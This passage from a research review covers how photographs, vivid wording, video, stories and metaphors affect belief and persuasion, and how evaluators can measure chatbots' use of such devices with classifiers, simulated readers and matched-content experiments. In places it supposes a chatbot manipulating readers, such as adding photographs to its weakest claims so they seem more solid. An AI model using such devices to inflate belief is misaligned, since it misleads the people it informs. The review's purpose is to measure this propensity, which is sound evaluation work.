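Conditioning changes how much people like something. A photograph can also change whether they believe a claim, even when the photograph provides no evidence for it. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) calls this effect "truthiness", a word borrowed from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

In their first two experiments, 140 students in New Zealand and Canada saw about 80 names of celebrities, half of them obscure. Some names appeared alone and others with a photograph of the person at work. For example, the photograph of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, showed him at a podium with a flag behind him. Half of the students had to judge quickly whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and the other half judged "This famous person is dead".

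When a name was unfamiliar, adding the photograph made students more likely to answer "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. This result helps separate the effect of form from the effect of content. A photograph conveys some information, for instance that John Key is a politician, but the same information can't be evidence both that he is alive and that he is dead, so the extra belief must have come from something else.

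Newman and colleagues suggest that people test a claim by looking for reasons to believe it, and that a photograph helps them find some. It may also make the claim easier to take in, and people may mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In another experiment, students were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a photograph of macadamia nuts. A volunteer who thought aloud during a later study accepted the claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches". Photographs clearly affected belief only in claims that people found difficult.

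Showing a photograph with a claim makes people slightly more likely to judge it true, and the effect is fairly reliable. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with about 1,750 people. The fifth found no significant effect, and the others found one of roughly 0.25 standard deviations. In the fourth, people judged 66% of the claims with photographs to be true, compared with 63% of those without, and in the sixth the figures were 67% and 63%. Some photographs repeatedly made people less likely to accept the claims shown with them.

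*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports an experiment in which people judged the same claims again after 48 hours, this time without photographs. According to King-Nyberg, the effect had hardly shrunk.

Repeating a claim increases belief in it much more than illustrating it does. Some of King-Nyberg's participants read all the claims once before judging them. In the fourth experiment, these participants accepted 73% of the claims, while people reading them for the first time accepted 56%. This 17-point difference is more than five times the effect of the photographs. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, also found strong effects of repetition and of a credible source, but none of pictures. They designed their experiments to detect medium-sized effects, so they could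 easily have missed a picture effect as small as King-Nyberg's. The evidence still suggests that a chatbot would make a claim more believable by repeating it once than by adding a photograph.

Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues found in *Registered report* (2026) that people judged images more credible if they had seen them before, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated.

### The effect depends on the comparison

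Whether an experiment detects the photo effect depends on what else each person sees. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, varied this in eight experiments. Some photographs showed the subject of the claim, and others were unrelated, such as a lizard next to a claim about thermometers. The table gives the results for seven of the experiments. Positive numbers mean that people were more inclined to answer "true" with a photograph than without one. The units come from a standard measure of this inclination, so only the signs and relative sizes matter.

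| What each person saw | People | Related photographs | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with related, unrelated and no photographs | 628 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Claims with one kind of photograph and claims with none | 381 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Only one of the three kinds of claim | 602 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

In the last row, nobody could compare claims that had photographs with claims that didn't, and the effect disappeared. The interval for related photographs runs from −0.11 to 0.07, so an effect as large as those in the first two rows is unlikely. Newman and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations, because a claim feels surprisingly easy to take in only if the person has just read harder ones.

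Evaluators of AI systems should therefore copy the mixture of pictures and plain text that people will see. The most obvious matched-content experiment would give one group of residents the illustrated leaflet about Weir Road and another group the plain one, and on these results it would probably find no photo effect. But people scrolling through a news feed, or reading a chatbot's partly illustrated answer, see some claims with pictures and some without. A model that put photographs beside its weakest claims might make them seem as solid as the rest.

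A related photograph can also reduce belief. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) reports experiments in which people judged comparisons, such as the claim that the price of shrimp would rise more than that of another product. A photograph of the first product made people more likely to accept the comparison, but a photograph of the second made them less likely to. A campaigner who wrote "Weir Road is more dangerous than Mill Lane" would do better to leave out a photograph of Mill Lane.

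Pictures may not make news more believable either. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, measured how much more people doubt true news than believe false news. The gap was 0.23 in studies that showed headlines alone and almost twice as large in studies that added pictures. People were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones with pictures. The studies also differed in many other ways, so the pictures may not have caused the extra doubt. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that pictures affect belief in political claims the way they affect belief in claims about macadamia nuts.

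### Vivid wording

Vivid descriptions might work in the same way as photographs. Newman and colleagues tested this in 2012 by replacing photographs of obscure celebrities with short descriptions. Next to John Key's name, for example, students read that he was a white male political leader with short brown straight hair, along with the word "podium". The descriptions made claims seem truer by about as much as the photographs did. The experiment had only 54 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference between words and pictures. But the result suggests that a few concrete details are enough to help people imagine that a claim is true.

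A well-known experiment on vividness also used irrelevant details. In *Can the availability heuristic explain vividness effects?*, Shedler and Manis (1986) asked people whether Mrs Johnson was a fit mother who should keep custody of her son. Everyone read the same arguments on both sides. For some readers, the arguments in her favour included extra details, such as that her son's toothbrush looked like Darth Vader. For others, the extra details were in the arguments against her. The first group rated her 5.8 out of 10 on average, and the second group 4.3.

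That would be 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but it compares vividness on one side with vividness on the other. If the two had equal and opposite effects, each would make a difference of about 7 or 8 points compared with a plain version. There was no plain version to check this against, just as there was none in the first studies of crime as a beast or a virus.

Many other researchers have looked for an effect like this and failed to find it. Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the early experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*. They found little evidence that concrete, colourful wording changes people's judgements more than dull wording does, and adding pictures to text usually made no difference. They suggested that vividness might matter more when messages compete for attention. In most experiments, participants read whatever the researcher gives them, so a dull message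 still gets read. But a resident who gets six leaflets through the door may read only the one that begins with Ruth on the kerb.

Vivid wording seems to make little difference, yet nearly everyone believes it persuades. Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) proposed an explanation in *The vividness effect: Elusive or illusory?* In their experiments, colourful language didn't change people's attitudes any more than plain language did, but people judged the colourful messages to be more persuasive. Participants may have confused being interested with being convinced, or assumed that other readers would be easier to sway. This mismatch between judged and actual persuasion is a serious problem for any study that measures persuasion by asking people how persuasive something is, as much of the research on AI-generated images does.

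### Political video and its transcript

Video adds pictures, voices, faces and movement to a message's words. The most direct test so far of whether this makes it more persuasive than text is *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The researchers collected 72 persuasive political clips. For each message, participants either watched the video, read a detailed transcript of it, or saw neither.

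People who watched a clip were more likely to believe that the events in it had happened than people who read the transcript. The video's advantage in changing attitudes and intended behaviour was much smaller. For attitudes, the form effect (video compared with transcript) was no larger than the content effect (transcript compared with nothing).

These two results are consistent because a video of a senator calling for a tax cut is good evidence that she called for one, but it adds very little to her reasons, which are also in the transcript. The large gain in credibility should therefore matter most when people dispute whether something happened, as they often do with fabricated footage.

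In an experiment on disinformation, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) found that adding images or video didn't always make false messages more credible or engaging. They compared messages as text, with AI-generated images, and with real video taken out of context. The messages were about either the disappearance of flight MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Video was more credible and engaging than text for the Ukraine messages but not for the MH370 ones, and AI images rarely did better than text or video. Fact-checks reduced the credibility of all the formats by about the same amount. The video was genuine, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an AI-generated clip that matched the false story exactly.

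### Pictures made by AI

AI image generators can produce pictures that affect people's feelings. The psychologist Maciej Behnke and colleagues used them to make 847 images intended to evoke 12 emotional states, from awe to disgust, and showed a selection to each of 2,470 people from 58 countries. Dolan (2026), in *AI can generate images that are just as effective ...*, reports that the images worked about as well as the photographs psychologists normally use. The AI images were often better at evoking amusement and awe, and slightly worse at evoking sadness and anger. The researchers think they were worse partly because safety filters had blocked mildly upsetting pictures. Images that matched the viewer's own culture had a slightly stronger effect.

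The participants looked at each image for four seconds and then rated their emotions. Nobody was trying to convince them. Someone who feels sad at a picture of Ruth on the kerb may still think closing the road is a bad idea.

In *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*, Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth (2026) came closer to measuring a form effect. They used AI to write arguments on five controversial topics and to create pictures for them. In the first study, people helped find the picture that best matched each argument. In the second, people judged the effect of the arguments with and without these pictures. The pictures appeared to make the arguments more effective, but the gain varied by topic.

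The words stayed the same, so any difference between the two versions must come from the picture. Part of that difference could still be a content effect, because a picture that fits an argument well may add its own claim. The larger problem is that participants judged how effective the arguments were. Based on the evidence from Collins and colleagues, a picture could raise these judgements without changing anyone's mind about the topic.

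The largest collection of such ratings is *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). It contains 28,454 images, from the image generator DALL-E and from Google, for 596 messages such as "Do not smoke". Each image illustrates a reason to follow the message, for instance that other people will appreciate a smoke-free environment. The researchers discarded images that didn't convey the intended reason clearly. In total, 2,521 people in South Korea rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the images motivated them to follow the advice.

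The average rating was 4.65, but ratings varied widely between messages. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, and images for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. Kim and colleagues suggest that people respond better to advice that is easy to follow and clearly necessary. That seems right, so a high rating may reflect the advice more than the picture, since most drivers would presumably agree to slow down near pedestrians without seeing a picture.

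To find the form effect, researchers would also need ratings of each message without an image, and of each message with its reason written out. The second comparison matters as much as the first because the pictures in *PVP* carry reasons by design. Kim and colleagues defend their use of ratings by arguing that earlier datasets used them, and that tracking real behaviour for 596 messages would be impractical and ethically difficult. That is reasonable for a dataset of that size, but an image generator trained to earn high ratings may produce pictures that people find impressive but don't act on.

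Belief is a more useful outcome. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true ones with real photographs. Participants rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for the headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For the false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence.

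These images differ from the photograph of macadamia nuts because they appear to show the event in the headline. A convincing fake photograph of a flood is, in effect, a false claim that there was a flood. The results are also correlations, and someone who finds an event plausible will probably think a picture of it looks realistic. Every headline came with an image, so the experiment can't show how many people would have believed the headlines alone.

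Guo and colleagues also asked 150 other people to rate their belief in the headlines without judging the images first. This group believed the false headlines slightly more than the group that judged the images (an average of 4.41 compared with 4.14) and the true headlines about equally. Looking closely at a picture may therefore offer some protection against false headlines, but the difference is equivalent to only about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

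After participants learned which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the realism of the image no longer made a difference. This looks more encouraging than the experiments in which discarded explanations kept affecting people's estimates. However, Guo and colleagues had told participants to base their new answers on the corrections, which made any leftover influence hard to detect.

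Engagement on social media is an even less direct measure of attitude change. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues studied 239,526 images posted on Instagram between April and August 2024, before the US presidential election. They used one AI model to identify memes and a detection tool from OpenAI to find AI-generated images. Memes got more engagement than other images, but AI-generated images did so only if they were also memes.

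Left-leaning accounts tended to use AI images to support their own side, while right-leaning accounts tended to use them to attack the other. Users also tended to choose synthetic faces that looked happier than those in real photographs. If conditioning works as it does in the laboratory, repeatedly showing a candidate with a happy crowd could make people like the candidate more. Likes and comments can't confirm this, because people mostly like posts they already agree with. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political memes had very little effect, even when researchers followed people over time, and sometimes provoked a backlash among strong partisans.

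## Automated scoring of stories, metaphors and images

To measure how often a chatbot uses a device, evaluators may have to label thousands of replies, too many to do by hand. Classifiers can label stories and metaphors well enough to give a rough rate, as long as evaluators check them against human labels and correct for their mistakes. AI models are much worse at judging whether a picture is persuasive, or which messages would change a reader's mind. Using a device often doesn't imply a large effect, as Google DeepMind's study of manipulative cues found.

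### Stories on ChangeMyView

Much of the work on detecting stories in arguments uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta symbol, which gives researchers a public record of successful persuasion.

For *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had seven students decide whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story. The texts came from the 100 discussions in which StorySeeker, an earlier classifier, had found the highest share of stories. StorySeeker is designed to detect a sequence of events involving one or more people.

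The students also rated six features of each text from 1 to 5. Three describe the text: agency (clearly defined characters drive the action), event sequencing (the events have an order in time) and world making (the text builds up a setting). The other three describe the reader's response: suspense over what will happen, curiosity about missing details of earlier events, and surprise. The Weir Road story would probably score well on curiosity, because it never explains how Ruth ended up on the kerb. World making was so rare that the researchers dropped it.

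They then trained small language models on these labels. The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are stories) with recall (the share of stories that the classifier flags) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best story classifier scored 0.84 on 124 texts that it hadn't seen in training. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that got a definition but no examples, scored 0.83, so training made little difference for stories. It made a large difference for some of the features, such as suspense, where the trained classifier scored 0.77 and Llama 0.20. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

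Nabhani and colleagues ran their classifiers on 963,253 ChangeMyView comments. More story-like comments earned more deltas, even after the researchers accounted for length and differences between authors. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the story score multiplied the odds of a delta by 1.57. About 1.1% of comments earn a delta, so for a typical comment this would raise the chance to about 1.8%. The table shows the odds ratio for each feature, first using the graded score and then using only whether the feature was present.

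| Feature | Odds multiplier, graded score | Odds multiplier, present or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Suspense | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Event sequencing | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Agency | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Surprise | 0.89 | 1.51 |

Surprise appears to reduce persuasion in one column and increase it in the other. Nabhani and colleagues think the graded figure is more accurate, because the yes-or-no version doesn't record how surprising a comment is. Alternatively, comments that score high on surprise may also score high on curiosity, which would make it hard for any statistical model to separate their effects.

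Two earlier studies of the same forum, one by StorySeeker's developers, found little or no link between stories and deltas. Even if the new result is right, it isn't a form effect. For example, someone who tells a story about leaving a religion probably also knows more about leaving one, and the poster may have given the delta for the information. Also, the curiosity score predicts how intrigued readers would be, so it may be high for any interesting comment.

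### Finding metaphors

Linguists have a standard procedure for finding metaphors, called MIP, and a more detailed version called MIPVU. The annotator first reads the whole text. Then, for each word, they work out what it means in context and use a dictionary to check whether it has a more basic meaning, which is usually more concrete. If it does, and readers can understand the meaning in context by comparing it with the basic one, the word counts as metaphorical.

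"Artery" passes this test, since its basic meaning is a blood vessel. "Cut" also passes in the plain argument about Weir Road, which says the closure would cut collisions, so by this standard the plain version contains a metaphor too. In one large collection of texts labelled with MIPVU, 22% of the tested words are metaphorical. Counting all of them would mostly measure ordinary English, so an evaluation should at least count new metaphors separately from conventional ones.

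The count also depends on the unit of analysis. MIPVU, which codes individual words, would find two metaphors in "Weir Road is an artery of this town, and it is bleeding", while a method that codes phrases could count the whole image as one.

*Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took the phrase-based approach. It tested ten models on 94 film reviews in which human coders had marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions. A version of GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned on most of the reviews did best, with a median F1 of 0.79. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.76 when the prompt included examples with explanations, and 0.73 with instructions alone.

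For comparison, studies of human annotators report a kappa of 0.56 to 0.70 with MIP and 0.74 to 0.88 with MIPVU. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fuoli and colleagues reasonably conclude that the best models aren't far from human reliability, although kappa and F1 are on different scales.

The fine-tuned model most often missed very familiar metaphors, such as "the very near future". It also missed some explicit comparisons, including a film that was "about as funny as a root canal", perhaps because schools teach that similes aren't metaphors. Missing familiar metaphors is a problem for research on persuasion, since people find some fallacies harder to detect when the metaphor is conventional.

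Scores can also drop on new material. In *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types*, Leto, Das and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.82 on a public benchmark but 0.64 on 100 examples from immigration tweets that they labelled themselves. The benchmark's answers may have been in the model's training data, or the tweets may be harder. Either way, a benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on chatbot replies about minimum wages.

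Counting metaphors also misses what they imply. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) compares "immigrants flood into our country" with "waves of immigrants". Both describe people as water, but "flood" suggests something that fills a space and that someone has to stop, while "waves" suggests a natural feature of the landscape. The paper therefore labels each metaphor with its source domain (here, water) and a semantic frame, which is a general type of situation such as filling.

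The trained model picked the right source domain out of 99 for 84% of test examples, compared with 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5, which were given only instructions. On finding metaphors in the MIPVU collection, the trained model scored 0.77, while Claude and Gemini scored only 0.33 and 0.34 because they labelled too many words as metaphorical. On two smaller collections that test only verbs, Claude and Gemini did about as well as the trained model or slightly better. Their low MIPVU scores are probably due as much to that collection's particular rules, which the trained model had learned from examples, as to any inability to understand metaphors.

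### Why graded labels can work better

Part of the error in all these scores comes from disagreement among the people who supply the correct answers. The seven students who labelled stories for *ARGUS* had a kappa of only 0.40. They fell into two groups that agreed better among themselves, with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61. Nabhani and colleagues split the texts at random into two halves and ranked the students from strictest to most lenient on each, and the order was the same. This suggests that some students consistently expected more from a story than others did, and that the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. They might well have disagreed about Weir Road, where two sentences of events lead into a paragraph of statistics.

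People disagree about whether a phrase is a metaphor for a similar reason. Someone who has heard busy roads called arteries all their life may no longer notice the comparison to blood vessels. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) had roughly eight people judge whether each of 1,600 tweets about immigration used metaphors such as water or vermin. Agreement was 0.32 on a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers on a pilot sample.

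A yes-or-no label hides such differences. If four of the seven students call a text a story, a majority vote labels it the same as a text that all seven call a story. A text with three votes gets the opposite label. A graded label records the share of people who said yes. In *ARGUS*, the classifier trained on graded labels scored 0.84 and the one trained on majority votes scored 0.76. That difference amounts to eight more correct answers on 124 test texts, and the two classifiers used different underlying models, so other researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

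Graded labels also show where a classifier is reliable. Mendelsohn and Budak measured how often their method, using GPT-4o, ranked a metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one. It did so 68% of the time when they counted a tweet as metaphorical if at least 10% of people said it was, and 87% of the time when they raised that threshold to 90%. The method was much better at finding metaphors that nearly everyone notices. It combined GPT-4o's word-level labels with a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembled sentences like "they flood in". Adding the second measure improved the results for every model they tested, perhaps because a tweet can evoke a metaphor without using its typical words.

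The choice between taking a majority vote and averaging the votes can greatly change a model's measured propensity. Suppose three of seven annotators see a story in each of a chatbot's replies. The chatbot's storytelling rate is zero by majority vote but 43% by average. The average seems more informative here, but it also counts careless answers as real opinions, so annotators still need clear instructions and some checks.

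### Judging pictures

Two recent studies tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can identify persuasive images. Both used *PVP*, the dataset in which people rated how strongly an image motivated them to follow a piece of advice.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, kept only the 562 image-message pairs that all four raters had scored very high or all four had scored very low. These should have been easy cases, but GPT-5 got only 69.6% of them right. It recognised 98.9% of the persuasive images, but only 51% of the images it called persuasive had high ratings. These figures imply that 178 pairs were persuasive and 384 were not, so always answering "unpersuasive" would have been right 68.3% of the time.

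The models seem to treat anything in a picture that is relevant to the message as evidence that the picture persuades. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model approved an image for the message "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found the image unpersuasive. Park and Kim found the same pattern across their data. Among low-rated images, GPT-5 was more likely to be wrong about those that contained a person or an object from the message.

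Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy, raised Qwen2.5-VL's from 55% to 68%, and lowered Gemma 3's from 64% to 51%. Training worked better. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on about 820 examples with written explanations, which raised the models' accuracy from 51–65% to 73–76%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the labels alone did almost as well, and the most accurate models didn't always give explanations that matched how they had reached their answers.

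Even a perfect judge of this kind would only predict ratings, which may differ from what people go on to believe or do. To measure propensity, evaluators could ask a model narrower questions, such as whether the picture shows a person, or an event that the text doesn't mention. In both studies, the models mainly had trouble judging how an image's contents affected persuasion, so they may be more reliable when they only have to describe the image.

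### Word lists and fixed rules

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, offer a more transparent way to score text. Their index has 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness, sentiment and urgency, which they divide into 55 smaller features. Most of these come from word lists and simple rules. For many features, the score depends on r, the number of matches per 100 words:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

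Two matches per 100 words give a score of 0.63 and four give 0.86, so each further match adds less. Anyone can look up which words produced a score. The lists are fixed, so the index will give the same text the same score next year, whereas a company may change or withdraw a language model that an evaluator uses as a judge.

The index mostly measures what it is supposed to. When people compared a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one, without knowing the scores, they agreed with the index on 86.2% of 289 pairs. Its scores also partly predict persuasion. On ChangeMyView, a simple statistical model using the 55 features reached an F1 of 0.59 in predicting deltas, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o with a short prompt. GPT-4o did better at predicting which of two arguments people would find more convincing (0.84 compared with 0.77).

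The index is poorly suited to stories and metaphors, though. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it handles long narratives and implicit framing poorly. Its nearest equivalent to a story score is a dimension called engagement, which covers features like personal pronouns, direct address and rhetorical questions. Higher engagement was associated with less persuasion in all four datasets they tested. One of these was ChangeMyView, where *ARGUS* found that stories were associated with more persuasion. Both results may be right, because people can use "I" and "you" often whether they are telling a story or quarrelling.

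### Correcting a rate for mistakes

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of a chatbot's replies as containing a story. Tests against human labels have shown that it flags 80% of real stories (a sensitivity of 0.8) and correctly leaves 90% of other replies unflagged (a specificity of 0.9). The flagged replies are a mixture of real stories and false alarms. If θ is the true share of replies with a story, then

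flagged share = 0.8 × θ + 0.1 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that act as judges:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

Of 1,000 replies, about 143 would contain stories, and the classifier would flag 114 of them. It would also wrongly flag 86 of the other 857 replies, so 43% of the 200 flagged replies would be false alarms.

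The correction matters even more for rare devices. This classifier would report a story rate of 10% even for a chatbot that never told a story. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a case in which only one item in 1,000 belongs to the category. A classifier that wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other items will produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

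Comparisons between chatbots can mislead if the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of a second chatbot's replies. With the same error rates, its true share is 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%, which is twice the first chatbot's share. But if the second chatbot's chatty style causes more false positives, so that the specificity for its replies is only 0.8, its true share is 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%, and most of the difference disappears. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore recommends checking and correcting each side of a comparison separately. Its own data had three differences, of about 2, 7 and 17 percentage points. If each rate could be wrong by 5 points, only the 17-point difference was sure to be in the right direction.

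The error rates are also estimates. If the specificity in the first example could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the corrected share could be from 8% to 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 0.6, the formula's denominator is 0.2, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected share.

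The same paper describes an alternative that starts from human labels. Suppose annotators find stories in 15% of a random sample of replies, while the classifier flags 22% of the sample and 20% of all replies. The sample evidently has a slightly higher share of stories than the full set, so the evaluator lowers the human figure by a fraction of that 2-point difference. If the fraction is one half, the estimate is 14%. This method needs new human labels for every chatbot, while the Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse old error rates if the classifier's error rates are the same for every chatbot.

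With either method, the human labels must come from the kind of text the evaluator wants to measure. *ARGUS* tested its classifiers on discussions chosen because they contained many stories, so the classifiers' error rates on a chatbot's replies could be quite different. The corrected figure still depends on what the annotators count as a story.

### Simulated readers

If language models could also stand in for human readers, evaluators could test thousands of messages without recruiting anyone. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. In each pair, only one reply had earned a delta from the original poster. Eight models played the role of the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their mind.

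The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappas from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. They were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are somewhat less damning than they sound, because the models knew nothing about the posters beyond what the posters had written, and the study didn't test how well other people would have predicted the deltas. Still, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so at least some of their errors are systematic.

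One of these errors concerns form. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Another model labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of simulated ones, on average. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of simulated ones. The evidence on emotion is thin, because only 1% of the replies, or about 60, relied on emotion alone. The result for all three appeals comes from about 900 replies, but it can't show which of the appeals the models overrated.

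If simulated readers are too stubborn or too gullible about all messages, the bias largely cancels out when an evaluator compares two of them, but a bias that depends on the type of appeal does not. For example, a simulated audience might prefer an expert's statement to a moving story when the real residents of Weir Road would prefer the story. The direction of the error is uncertain, because the study counted personal experience as a source of credibility. A story like the one about Ruth could lose points with simulated readers for its emotion and gain them back because the narrator was there.

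The wording of the prompt can matter more than the message. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when asked to play the poster, but only about 20% when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

More elaborate simulations may behave more like people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs after each message in a conversation with a persuasive AI. They then built a simulated person with a network of linked beliefs, each with its own probability. The program splits every message into separate arguments and shifts the beliefs that each argument concerns. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, from 0 to 100. The network scored 81, real people scored 80 and an ordinary language model playing a person scored 65. The near-tie with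 real people is less impressive because the judge was also a language model. The AI persuaders also ranked differently depending on which simulated person was used, so a developer who relied on a single simulator could pick the wrong model as the most persuasive.

Moore and colleagues also chose how susceptible each simulated person is to logic, emotion or authority. A story moves the simulated people who are susceptible to emotion because the researchers set them up that way, so the simulator can't be used to find out how strongly stories affect real people.

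## Separating the effect of form from the effect of content

To measure a form effect, an evaluation has to recruit real people. In a matched-content experiment, some people read a message that uses a device and others read a plain message with the same claims. It is hard to make the two messages differ only in form. In the closest large experiment with AI-written messages, four ways of delivering an argument were about equally persuasive, but the experiment tested tailoring and conversation, not stories or metaphors.

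### From a chatbot's reply to a fair comparison

An evaluator could run the experiment in six steps:

1. Collect replies in which the model uses the device. Sample them at random, because the most striking ones will overstate what the model usually does.
2. Ask a group of readers to write down everything each message claims, including anything it only hints at.
3. Write a plain version that makes all of these claims and no others. Keep the value judgement and the recommendation.
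4. Show new readers one version each, without telling them what the study is about, and have them tick the claims it makes on a list. Add a few claims that neither version makes, such as "The council has already approved the plan", to catch people who tick everything.
5. Randomly assign a third set of people to read the device version, the plain version or no message.
6. Ask everyone the same questions about the issue and compare the groups' average answers.

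Suppose that in step 4, 70% of the story's readers tick "A pedestrian was hurt on Weir Road in March", but only 10% of the plain version's readers do. The plain version then needs another sentence to convey that claim. Evaluators should decide how big a gap they will accept before they see the results, because afterwards they could use a mismatch to explain away results they dislike. The people who check the claims shouldn't take part in step 5, because going through a checklist may make them read more critically.

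A language model can draft the list of claims and the plain version, but people should still do the checking, because a model that missed a hint when writing the plain version may well miss it again.

### Dividing up nine points

In a new set of invented numbers for Weir Road, average support for the closure is 50 among people who read nothing, 56 among those who read the plain argument and 59 among those who read the story about Ruth. The content effect is then 6 percentage points and the form effect is 3, for a total of 9.

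The experiments on political video used the same three groups, with a transcript as the plain version.

Suppose the check in step 4 shows that the plain argument left out the injured pedestrian. The evaluator adds a sentence about her, and the new version averages 58.

| Plain version | Average support | Content effect (pp) | Form effect (pp) | Total effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claims only | 56 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
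| Stated and implied claims | 58 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Two-thirds of the apparent form effect came from a fact that the story implied. Both plain versions are worth keeping in the experiment because together they divide the 9 points into 6 for the stated claims, 2 for the implied claim and 1 for the form. An opponent of the closure could answer the implied claim, for example by pointing out that Ruth had stepped into the road without looking, but there is no obvious way to answer the effect of the form.

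The two effects always add up to the total, so the sum doesn't show that form and content work independently. To test whether they do, the evaluator could have another group read only the two sentences about Ruth. If this group averages 51, the scene adds 1 point on its own but 3 points before the original plain argument. The scene would then seem to persuade mainly by getting people to take the collision figures seriously. This kind of interaction is one reason forbidding a chatbot to use facts doesn't reveal its form effect.

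### One argument, four kinds of delivery

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to change how an AI delivered a political argument while keeping the argument itself the same. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

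- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people persuade themselves

Two control groups read or chatted about board games. Everyone answered three policy questions before and after.

Most of the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points more than the controls. Only the motivational interview about immigration had no significant effect. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation, and the interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had expected persuasion to increase from the generic message to the tailored message, then the direct conversation, then the interview. The experiments had enough participants to detect differences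 of about 2 points, so smaller advantages are still possible.

To check that the content hadn't changed, Argyle and colleagues turned all the text that GPT-4 had written for each person into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. On a two-dimensional map of these embeddings, the four kinds of delivery formed separate clusters. They then had GPT-4o write a one-sentence summary of the main argument each person had received, and mapped the summaries. The summaries for the four kinds of delivery overlapped, while those of liberal and conservative arguments stayed apart. They conclude that the delivery varied but the core content didn't.

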